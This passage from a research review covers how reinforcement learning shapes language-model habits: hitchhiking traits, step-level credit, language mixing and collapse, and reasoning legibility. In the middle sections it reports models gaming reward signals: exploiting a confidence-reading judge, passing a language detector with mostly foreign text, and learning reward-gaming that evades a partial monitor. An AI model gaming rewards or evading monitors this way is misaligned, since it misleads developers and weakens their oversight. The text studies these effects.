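The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update raised the probability of outputs with the trait more than that of outputs without it. Suppose half of all outputs succeed, and a phrase appears in 60 percent of the successes and 40 percent of the failures. If an update multiplies the probability of each success by 1.1 and each failure by 0.9, then E[ω s] is 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51. The share of outputs containing the phrase therefore rises from 50 to 51 percent, and the covariance is the difference, 0.01.

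The other part, E[ω Δs], is the transmission term, which covers changes in the score of a fixed output. It is zero for traits of the text itself, because a sentence about goblins is still about goblins after the model is updated. It matters when researchers measure a trait as a pattern of activity inside the network, since the same text may produce a different pattern after an update.

The equation is an identity, and its derivation doesn't use the reward. It holds for any update to any model, including supervised fine-tuning and even random damage to the weights, provided the update does not produce outputs that were impossible before. A close match with experimental results therefore shows that the researchers estimated the equation's terms well, but not why the probabilities changed. To show why, researchers have to control how the trait relates to the reward.

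### Tests with controlled traits

Soubki and colleagues first tested a case where the trait could not affect the reward. Their policy was a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every prompt–action pair had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a trait that was either present or absent. The researchers varied the correlation between the trait and quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when this correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

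The effect can be large. Suppose half of all actions have the trait, and its association with quality is 0.5 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1. Then about 83 percent of the best actions have it, so a policy that found the best action for every prompt would show the trait that often, even though the trait itself was never rewarded.

In the table, each prompt has its own probabilities, so an accidental association on one prompt doesn't affect the others, and such associations tend to cancel out across 512 prompts. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit it learns on one task may appear on another. For example, some of Reflection AI's training tasks had a simulated user who left out information, so the agent needed to ask follow-up questions. After training on them, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

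Soubki and colleagues ran a further test on 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate patterns. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. During 20 updates on school arithmetic, features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally became less active. The sampled covariance matched the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98, which was expected because the relation is an identity. The more informative result is that the association before training indicated the direction of a feature's change, but not its size, since the features levelled off after about three to five updates while accuracy continued to improve.

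### Hitchhiking or a shortcut

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in the control runs, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds.

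To measure the influence of hints, the researchers gave each model 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it and when the hint recommended another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, ended up following almost none. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over all 100 updates matched the measured change to within 0.033.

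Following the hints earned reward, so the behaviour was a learned shortcut, although Soubki and colleagues present it as hitchhiking. Responses could be no longer than 16 tokens and the prompt asked for a single letter, so a small model had almost no room to calculate. Guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much. Copying is no better than guessing when the hints are 25 percent accurate, and worse when they are 10 percent accurate. The results fit this arithmetic. Changing an answer to match the hint directly changes the expected reward, whereas adding the trait to an action in the table experiment would not have changed its reward.

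The other view is right in a narrow sense, because a rewarded behaviour did strengthen an unrewarded one. The measured trait was following *wrong* hints, which never led to a reward during training. The model could not tell wrong hints from right ones, so as it learned to follow right hints, it also became more willing to follow wrong ones. But the rewarded habit was using the hint as evidence, and an explanation of the cause has to include this.

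The formal definition of hitchhiking covers traits that cause reward as well as traits that only accompany it. It requires only that an untargeted trait's selection term, averaged over a run, is not zero. For traits of the text, that average is the total change in the trait divided by the number of updates, so the definition also covers the habit of checking one's arithmetic, which makes answers more accurate. The paper's opening example has the same ambiguity. The paper uses long-tailed widowbirds to illustrate a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it, but in the field study it cites, lengthening the males' tails increased their mating success.

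To tell whether a trait helped earn the reward or only appeared alongside it, a researcher would have to change the trait and keep the rest of the output the same. If deleting "as the saying goes" from a set of solutions leaves the reward unchanged, the phrase did not help earn it. If accuracy drops when "wait" is deleted and the model continues from there, the word was helping the model reach correct answers.

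### From accounting to prediction

The Price equation cannot forecast an update, because its inputs include the probabilities after that update. Reflection AI, also drawing on population genetics, tried to forecast changes from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began.

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts and earns g standard deviations more reward than the alternatives within the same group. Advantages average to zero, so rollouts with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − π), and those without it have −gπ. In Reflection AI's model, each batch raises the log-weight of a behaviour by its frequency times its average advantage, multiplied by a learning constant k. The behaviour therefore gains k g π(1 − π) and the alternatives lose the same amount. Its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)), change at the rate

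2 k g π(1 − π)

A behaviour spreads if its g is positive, declines if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning if g is near zero. The factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours slow to change, which is also why the three-text example favoured the more common of two right answers. If g stays constant, a habit that starts in 1 percent of rollouts takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10 percent, and a habit that starts in 0.1 percent takes about 76 times as long. Supervised fine-tuning therefore strongly influences which habits reinforcement learning can amplify within a run of practical length.

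Reflection AI fitted the constant on one completed run and reused it for others. Its largest test was of reward, which under the same theory should rise in proportion to the spread of rewards within groups. Across 318 post-training runs, the predicted gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, explaining about 62 percent of the variation. A simpler forecast, based only on the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts, correlated at 0.46, explaining about 21 percent.

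Those 318 runs tested forecasts of reward, which is a different problem from forecasting habits. For habits, Reflection AI reports that the equation predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company then used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes against heavily templated answers and needless formatting. This is useful evidence that a developer can act on an association before the habit spreads. But the measurements came from only a few dozen groups. If there were 40 groups of eight rollouts each, a habit in 1 percent of rollouts would appear about three times, too few to estimate g with any confidence. The forecast also assumes that g holds steady, but the internal features levelled off in the arithmetic experiment, which suggests that associations with reward can fade quickly.

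Neither approach identifies what makes training favour a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by the AI safety organization Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures behind a change in how often a trait occurs, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The researchers hope these measurements will let others compare explanations that so far rest mostly on qualitative argument, and help developers identify and remove the pressure that favours a misaligned trait.

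### Credit for individual steps

If uniform credit spreads irrelevant habits, an obvious remedy is to give credit in smaller units. GiGPO, proposed by Feng and colleagues, keeps GRPO's comparison of whole rollouts and adds a comparison of single steps. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of an online shop. GiGPO collects every action the agent took in that situation and compares what followed, which requires no additional rollouts.

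In one of their examples, an agent is looking at a page of search results. In one rollout it opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it, which earns a reward of 1. In another rollout it clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. GiGPO discounts later rewards, so each action's return depends on how soon the reward followed. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the actions at the results page compare as follows, where the step advantage is the return minus the average of the three returns:

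| Action at the results page | Discounted return | Whole-rollout advantage | Step advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item (right) | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.36 | +0.86 |
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.73 | +0.50 | +0.19 | +0.69 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.50 | −0.54 | −1.04 |

Here each advantage is a plain difference from the average, one of the two forms Feng and colleagues allow, and the step advantage has the same weight as the rollout advantage. The right click now gets a larger advantage than the wrong one, whereas GRPO would have given both the same. The wrong click still gets a substantial positive advantage because its rollout eventually succeeded.

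In tests with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO improved on GRPO by more than 12 percent on ALFWorld and more than 9 percent on WebShop, a simulated shop. Its extra calculation added less than 0.002 percent to training time. Later work has built on the method. *TAPO* (2026) starts from the same objection to whole-rollout credit. *State2State* (2026) adds a stage of training on data from the agent's environment before reinforcement learning. It used GiGPO to check whether that stage still helped when the algorithm already gave credit by step.

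These gains in task success do not show that the agents wrote better, and there are reasons to expect only a partial effect on language. All tokens within a step still share one advantage. A 50-step ALFWorld attempt with 20,000 tokens has about 400 tokens per step, so a stray phrase shares step-level credit with a few hundred tokens instead of thousands. Each token's total advantage also still includes the whole-rollout advantage. Finally, the method can compare actions only when the same situation recurs. A shopping site has a fixed set of pages, but a programming agent changes its files as it works and may never return to exactly the same state. An action with nothing to compare it to has a step advantage of zero, so it receives only GRPO's uniform credit.

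A learned value estimate, such as the one from PPO's second network, can be used to assign credit even when situations do not repeat. The credit for a passage can be the change in the estimated chance of success from its start to its end. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 when an agent begins a debugging task, stays at 0.5 after a remark about the weather, rises to 0.9 after the decisive correction and reaches 1 when the tests pass. The remark gets 0 credit, the correction 0.4 and the final steps 0.1. With a perfect estimate, an irrelevant habit would get no credit on any rollout, even one that succeeded by luck.

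In practice, a value network's estimates contain errors, and an error can create a habit. If the network rates a text 0.1 too high whenever it contains "I have verified this", then writing that sentence earns +0.1 even though it doesn't change the odds of success. When the estimate later falls back, the penalty goes to later tokens, not to that sentence. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, GiGPO outperformed the methods that trained a value network, even though a value network should in theory assign credit better.

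### Intermediate rewards and penalties

Developers can also reward partial progress, such as making a valid tool call or passing part of a test suite. This gives the algorithm something to learn from when complete successes are rare. It helps with credit assignment only if the algorithm assigns each reward to the steps that led to it. If the software adds all the rewards into one total per rollout, every token is again credited with the same total.

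Each new reward also gives the agent something new to exploit. If a search earns 0.1 and a solved task earns 1, an agent that makes 12 pointless searches and gives up earns 1.2, while one that solves the task after a single search earns 1.1. Rewarding progress and deducting the same amount when it is lost would stop an agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly gaining and losing the same progress, but someone still has to define progress correctly.

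Reflection AI ran into a related problem when it scored answers to factual questions on a five-level scale that rewarded a confident correct answer more than a hedged one. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The company switched to a three-level scale (1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer) and tightened the judge's instructions. Partial credit also worked less well on tasks with about 22 requirements each. The model met all of them more often when training rewarded only complete success than when it rewarded the share of requirements met.

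Soubki and colleagues suggest penalizing an unwanted trait directly by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. They did not test this, but Reflection AI used a similar method against the unnecessary follow-up questions. It added two graders to its helpfulness reward, one for padding such as needless questions and one for withholding an answer. It weighted each penalty according to how well the grader's flags agreed with human labels. The questions became less frequent.

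Needless questions are easy to recognize, but penalties are riskier when the detector makes systematic mistakes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) studied models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, using flawed rewards that encouraged gaming and a monitor that caught only some of it. Penalizing the flagged outputs taught the models to game the reward in ways the monitor missed. Cloud's alternative leaves the monitor out of the reward and lets flagged outputs update only a separate set of added parameters, which the developer removes after training. This reduced or stopped the gaming, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks.

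## Controlled experiments on language mixing and unreadable reasoning

Researchers saw reinforcement learning change the meanings of words before anyone applied it to large language models. In a referential game, one agent describes an object and another tries to pick it out from several. Sullivan and Koller cite Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), who trained small language models to play such games with each other and saw word meanings shift. If the reward depends only on picking the right object, the agents can use any word for it as long as they both use it the same way. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) started with agents that knew no language, and rewarding them for reaching goals was enough for them to invent a simple code out of abstract symbols.

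DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without a conversation partner, but it still mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace. DeepSeek attributes this to the starting model, which was trained mostly on those two languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that belong to the target language. This was added directly to the rest of the reward, so if a correct answer earns 1, a correct answer with a trace entirely in the wrong language scores no more than a wrong answer with a trace entirely in the right one.

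*DeepSeek-R1* includes an ablation of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate other models' reasoning. The model's language consistency gradually declined during reinforcement learning without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. A slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence that language mixing helps reasoning, though later papers often cite the result as a sign that it does.

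### Reasoning that moves into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studied such changes in five languages. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then used GRPO to train three small models on each translation, rewarding only correct answers. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) had learned mainly from English text, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) had more multilingual training. A program measured the language of each trace by removing the mathematics and sorting the remaining words by script.

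OLMo 2 moved to English in all five languages. The other two models did so only in some cases, as this selection of results shows:

| Model | Language of the problems | Accuracy before and after | Words in that language before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Chinese | 26% → 60% | 76% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | Ukrainian | 54% → 71% | 83% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | Thai | 58% → 75% | 94% → 84% |
| Llama 3.2 | Chinese | 62% → 69% | 96% → 94% |
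| Qwen2.5 | Thai | 37% → 68% | 87% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | Ukrainian | 35% → 40% | 99% → 99% |

The paper calls this pattern cross-lingual collapse. Accuracy rises while the reasoning reverts to the language that dominated the model's original training text. In Llama's Ukrainian run, most of the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy climbed sharply over the same steps.

The proposed mechanism is that some rollouts happen to be in English, those rollouts succeed more often, and GRPO gives their tokens a positive advantage. Results from a larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, support this. Before training, it solved 82 percent of the test problems in English but only about 50 percent in Chinese. After GRPO on the Chinese problems, it solved 83 percent of them, close to its earlier English score, and its reasoning was nearly all in English. The model had apparently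 learned to apply arithmetic it could already do in English.

This complete switch goes further than the filtered model from the theory would predict. Before training, Llama solved about 80 percent of the problems in English and 54 percent in Ukrainian, so discarding the wrong attempts would multiply the odds of an English trace by only about 1.5. But the filtered model always answers correctly, which a small model cannot do in either language. As long as English succeeds more often, each further shift towards it raises the average reward, so training keeps favouring English until no Ukrainian is left.

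Training on harder problems can cause a previously stable model to start switching languages. After 2,000 updates on Korean GSM8K, 94 percent of Qwen2.5's words were still in Korean. Adding harder problems to the training data reduced this share to 14.5 percent on GSM8K and 2 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 more difficult math problems, while accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27 to 47 percent. The switching also carried over to general-knowledge questions in Korean, where only 23 percent of the words were Korean, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on the easier problems.

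Supervised fine-tuning on the same mixture of problems, with solutions translated into Korean, kept 97 percent of the words in Korean but scored only 31 percent on MATH500. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuning examples showed the model which language to use, while the reward did not depend on language.

The paper concludes that drift is worst in languages with little training text, such as Thai and Ukrainian, but its results only partly support this. In the four runs that trained Llama or Qwen on those two languages, each model collapsed in only one language, and it was a different language for each. The paper reports a single figure for each combination of model and language, with no spread across random seeds, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Llama's accuracy in its Thai run also rose by 16 points while its reasoning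 stayed mostly in Thai, so a large gain does not require switching languages.

### The price of staying in one language

The researchers then tried to keep Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian by several methods:

| Training on Ukrainian GSM8K | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 83% |
| GRPO with reward for correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Added reward of half the Ukrainian share | 62.5% | 82% |
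| Added bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85% |
| Discarding rollouts that are mostly English | 63.8% | 88% |
| Lower sampling temperature (0.8 instead of 1) | 65.6% | 81% |
| Training on four languages together | 63.5% | 80% |

With every method, the model scored 5 to 9 points lower than the collapsed model but kept between half and two thirds of the gain from training. Reinforcement learning therefore also improved results when the model reasoned mainly in Ukrainian.

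The size of the bonus explains why the language rewards worked. With a bonus of 0.5 for a fully Ukrainian trace, switching to English increases the expected reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gap between Llama's English and Ukrainian scores before training was about 26 points, so a bonus of 0.2 would probably have been too small.

A consistency reward can also make GRPO reinforce small differences in language as strongly as differences in correctness. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, four of them fully Ukrainian and four 98 percent Ukrainian. Rewarding correctness alone would produce no update. With the consistency bonus, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.49, and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. This may explain part of the lost accuracy,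 but not all of it, because discarding English rollouts doesn't change the reward and still lowered accuracy by 7 points. Most of the loss probably comes from keeping the model from using the language it performs better in.

Lowering the temperature instead makes unlikely tokens rarer in the rollouts, so the policy rarely starts in English and GRPO has few English attempts to reinforce. This method reduced accuracy the least. DeepSeek had also lowered the temperature, from 1 to 0.7, in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning because higher values produced incoherent text.

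Other work finds different effects on accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when the reward covered only accuracy. Adding a consistency term fixed this without reducing accuracy. *LANG* (2026) measured the trade-off by prompting a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of training it. Instructions raised its consistency from 23 to 85 percent on one benchmark but lowered its accuracy by 11.3 percent. The paper's own training method combines a consistency reward with hints in several languages. It beat GRPO with an ordinary consistency reward by 24 percent on one benchmark and 19 percent on another, on a score that counts an answer only if it is correct and the reasoning is in the right language.

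*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the reward by a language term instead of adding one. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however good its Cantonese, which removes the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. The larger of its two models reasoned in Cantonese, unlike an earlier checkpoint, and its benchmark average was within 1.2 points of that checkpoint's. The two checkpoints differ in more than the language term, so this comparison does not isolate the term's effect on benchmark scores.

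How well a consistency reward works depends on its language detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a method that labels each whole response as being in the right language or not, and also rewards agreement with a stronger model's reasoning. The policy gamed the detector by writing just enough Thai, for example, to pass while filling the trace with English and Chinese words. A developer who tracked only the detector's labels would have concluded that the language problem was solved.

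### Where Chinese–English mixing comes from

In cross-lingual collapse, one language replaces another. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) instead studied how models strong in both English and Chinese alternate between languages within a trace. They gave each model MATH500 in both languages and counted the language switches in the traces, ignoring formulas.

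On the Chinese problems, Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained only on text prediction, switched languages in 15 percent of its responses. After supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, the rate was 9 percent. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Li and colleagues place in the RLVR group, switched in 77 percent of its responses, with about seven switches per problem. On English problems, it switched in only 0.6 percent of responses. Most of its switches on the Chinese problems were brief, since only 4 percent of its tokens there were in English.

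Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the training stage that brings out mixing, because earlier stages reward text that people like to read while RLVR does not constrain the reasoning. They call this conclusion preliminary, since the models also differ in other parts of their training. Their DeepSeek results are another reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is known for mixing, switched languages in 11 percent of responses, while R1, which was trained with the consistency reward, switched in 27 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they always chose the most probable token, which misses switches that appear only in random sampling. If so, their method may also understate mixing in the other models.

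A better test follows one model through training. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints of a model with 1.5 billion parameters as it learned mathematics through GRPO:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score when mixed | Average score in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
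| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | none left |

This is the pattern the Price equation describes. Mixed responses scored higher than the others, and training made them more common until they were the only kind. This pattern does not show that mixing caused the higher scores, because a better method of solution might come with more switching. Li and colleagues say that mixed responses consistently did better, but they did worse at step 1,200. That reversal may be noise. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests about 64 responses per checkpoint, so the single-language average at that step may come from only nine responses. The test problems were also in English, where the larger distilled models in the same paper never mixed languages, so what happened in this small model may be unusual.

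Some switches replaced a phrase with a shorter or more exact one. For example, "undefined" is a single token in English, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and have other meanings. Other switches used English names for technical ideas, such as "Pythagorean identity", or set phrases like "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which may have come from earlier training examples. Sometimes the model changed language completely when it was stuck, and it usually still failed to solve the problem.

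### Which prompts and subjects bring it out

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested 12 reasoning models on a much wider range of prompts. The models included R1, its distilled versions and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The prompts were questions on 18 subjects in 15 languages, plus logic puzzles in six languages about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle had two to eight characters, and the number of characters set its difficulty. To measure mixing, the researchers used a program to identify the language of each line in a trace, then calculated the entropy of the resulting mixture.

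English and Chinese prompts mostly produced reasoning in the language of the prompt. Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts produced more mixing, usually with English or Chinese. Mixing generally increased with difficulty. For a distilled R1 model with 70 billion parameters, the entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Difficulty is not the only cause, because science and mathematics questions produced more mixing than humanities questions even though the models were about equally accurate on both. Technical vocabulary, much of which models learn from English text, is another likely cause.

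Entropy can miss the models that have collapsed most completely into one language. If a model answers every Hindi question entirely in English, its output contains only one language and the entropy is zero. Labelling whole lines also hides single foreign words, which Li and colleagues found to be common.

Distilled models mixed languages more than the models they were fine-tuned from. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, average entropy on the puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23. DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning alone, without directly training them on a reward. Imitation was therefore enough to pass on the mixing, though reinforcement learning may have produced it originally.

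### Taking a language away

Both groups blocked language mixing to find out whether it helps. At each step, their software set the probability of tokens from unwanted languages or scripts to zero, so the model could generate only the remaining tokens.

When Li and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH500, which has 500 problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017). The same restriction improved accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues think the model had learned this kind of problem best in Chinese but switched to English by default.

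They acknowledge that the restriction itself may do harm. Making a model write something else when it is about to write "undefined" disrupts what it would normally write, whether or not English was helping it to reason.

Wang and colleagues restricted which script models could reason in on the logic puzzles. Making models reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44 to 115 percent relative to unrestricted reasoning, so restriction was not harmful in itself in these experiments. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in the native script gave the lowest accuracy. For English, French and Chinese, the native script did about as well as no restriction, and the other script did markedly worse.

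In one of their comparisons, allowing both Latin and Chinese characters worked no better than allowing only one of them, and adding the script of the question made results worse. If switching between languages helped in itself, the settings that allowed more scripts should have done better. The benefit seems to come from using a language in which the model reasons well.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' layers with the logit lens, a technique that converts the activity in each layer into the word that layer would predict. With Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated nearly all the layers, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. Across difficulty levels, the share of each script inside the model correlated with its share in the written trace, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.996. Each correlation uses only seven points, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty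 will correlate. The dominance of Latin script in the layers is more informative, because it suggests that a model switching to English is dropping a translation step.

### Useful switches and idle ones

Li and colleagues also tried to judge individual language switches. From the same point in a trace, they had the model finish once with the switch and once without it. A switch counted as beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if the result was the same. Some of the switches occurred naturally and were blocked for the comparison, while others were forced at points where both languages were likely.

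In the college entrance problems, 76 percent of the 2,670 labelled switches were neutral, 14 percent beneficial and 10 percent harmful. Some of the beneficial switches may have helped for reasons unrelated to language, because changing one word early in a long solution can change the rest of it and sometimes lead to the right answer by luck. Forcing the model to swap one Chinese word for another would show how often that happens. Without this comparison, the small surplus of beneficial over harmful switches is hard to interpret.

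They then trained a small probe network to predict the effect of a switch from the model's internal activity. As the model generated new solutions, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would be beneficial. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the entrance problems. Each test used about a fifth of the problems, so the gain on the entrance problems comes from sets of about 24 questions, where one question is worth about 4 points. On a competition set of 30 problems, one version of the probe raised accuracy by 3.3 points, or one problem, and another produced no gain. These results suggest that the effect of a switch is partly predictable, but the gains are too small to establish it.

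The experiments give only weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that mixing is a deliberate strategy. They do show that a model gains a good deal from moving to a language it reasons better in, and that reinforcement learning trains the model to use this gain. Mixing helps when the model switches to its better language and hurts when it leaves that language out of habit, as on the entrance problems. Most single switches appear not to affect the answer. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment on logic puzzles by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which responses without mixing were more accurate, so whether mixing helps or hurts depends on the model and the task.

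### Guessing answers from unfinished reasoning

A bilingual reader can follow most mixed traces, so these studies don't explain why some reasoning makes no sense in any language. Readability also has no agreed definition. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, based for example on whether a weak checker can detect bad responses or whether a person can follow the text. It adds that a trace can read smoothly and still skip steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

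Observations of finished models can also mislead. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical reasoning before a clear answer. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a repeat of the R1 test with only the hosting company changed. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29 percent had scored above 7 in the original. Some of the nonsense may therefore have come from how the original host ran the model rather than from its training.

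Sullivan and Koller avoided this problem by training their own models. They started with three models trained only to predict text (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and trained each on GSM8K with RLVR and, separately, with SFT. The RLVR runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with groups of 64 or 128 rollouts because correct answers were rare at first. The SFT runs trained the models to imitate the dataset's worked solutions. After searching for the best settings, they repeated each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

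To measure readability, they cut each trace at ten points, from the very beginning to 90 percent of the way through. Three other small models, all trained to follow instructions, saw the partial trace without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the answer the trained model went on to give, whether or not that answer was correct. If readers can tell where the reasoning is heading, the reasoning is legible in this sense. Sullivan and Koller plotted the difference between RLVR and SFT at each cut and reported the area under the curve, where a negative number means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow:

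| Model | Accuracy with RLVR | Accuracy with SFT | Legibility to other models | Legibility to sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

RLVR made Llama and Gemma less legible than SFT did, but Qwen was about equally legible after either. Unequal accuracy does not explain this pattern, because it also appeared when RLVR and SFT checkpoints had similar accuracy. In that comparison, the difference in legibility between RLVR and SFT was −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen.

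The size of the effect is hard to judge because the areas have no stated scale. If the ten cuts span a distance of about 1, Qwen's +0.56 would require an average difference of about 60 percentage points, which seems unlikely because early cuts give readers almost no information. More likely, the area is the sum of the differences across cuts. In that case, Llama's −0.24 means that readers guessed right two or three percentage points less often on average, which would be a consistent but small effect.

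For the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma read each other's reasoning less well than the SFT runs did, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. This would matter for safety, since a developer could not rely on another run of the same model to read the reasoning. But the SFT runs had all copied the same set of solutions, which would make them alike anyway. And text that is harder for every reader to follow would also be harder for the other runs, even if they had all drifted the same way.

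The test also depends on the order in which information appears in a trace. The SFT traces resemble the dataset's terse solutions, while Llama's RLVR traces tend to restate each quantity in a full sentence. A wordier trace may reach the decisive calculation later, so readers who see only the first 60 percent have less information, even if every sentence is clear. The readers may also have seen GSM8K-style solutions in their own training.

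Some examples show a change in meaning. In one problem, Llama gave a total for the sheep in three cities that included only two of them, then added the third and reached the right answer. In another, it wrote that 2 − 25 = 23, where the SFT version correctly had 25 − 2. A person can work out what both were meant to say, but only by ignoring what the text literally says. Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the traces affected the answers. When they replaced a model's trace with one it had written for a different problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run.

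### Novelty as the explanation

Sullivan and Koller argue that Qwen was different because the task was not new to it. After answering a question, the untrained models went on to invent more questions, and the reward counted only the last answer in the response. Qwen's first answer was right in 41 percent of cases and its last in another 20 percent. Learning to stop after the first answer would therefore have raised its score from 20 to about 61 percent, roughly two thirds of its total gain. Llama and Gemma started at 8 and 3 percent by the same combined count, so they had to learn to solve the problems.

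This is a reasonable explanation, but it rests on three models, and Qwen differed from the other two in more than how new the task was to it. Qwen was also larger, came from a different developer and ended up far more accurate. The explanation doesn't fit the other two models well either, because the task was newest to Gemma, yet Gemma drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller reply that Gemma succeeded so rarely that GRPO had little signal to train on and could not change it much. They may well be right, but three models cannot test the explanation if a newer task can lead to either more drift or less.

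A stronger test would train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The Korean experiment with Qwen2.5 comes close, since adding harder problems made a stable model switch to reasoning in English. But reasoning in English was hardly new for Qwen. The OLMo result is clearer, because that model could already solve most of the problems in English, and its language changed almost completely. If such a change counts as drift, drift does not require a novel task. Novelty could still explain unfamiliar uses of words within one language, as in Llama's sheep problem.

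Sullivan and Koller used a single dataset of short problems in all their runs and capped responses at 256 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write more than 65,000. Their experiments therefore could not show behaviors that develop only in long reasoning.

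## Controlled experiments on collapse in multi-turn agents

Much of the text in an agent's rollout, such as search results, error messages and descriptions of a game board, comes from outside the policy. Trainers leave this text out of the update, but the policy still conditions on it when generating its next turn. The reward usually arrives only after many decisions. Several groups have trained small agents under these conditions until the agents broke down, and recorded which measurements changed first.

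### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

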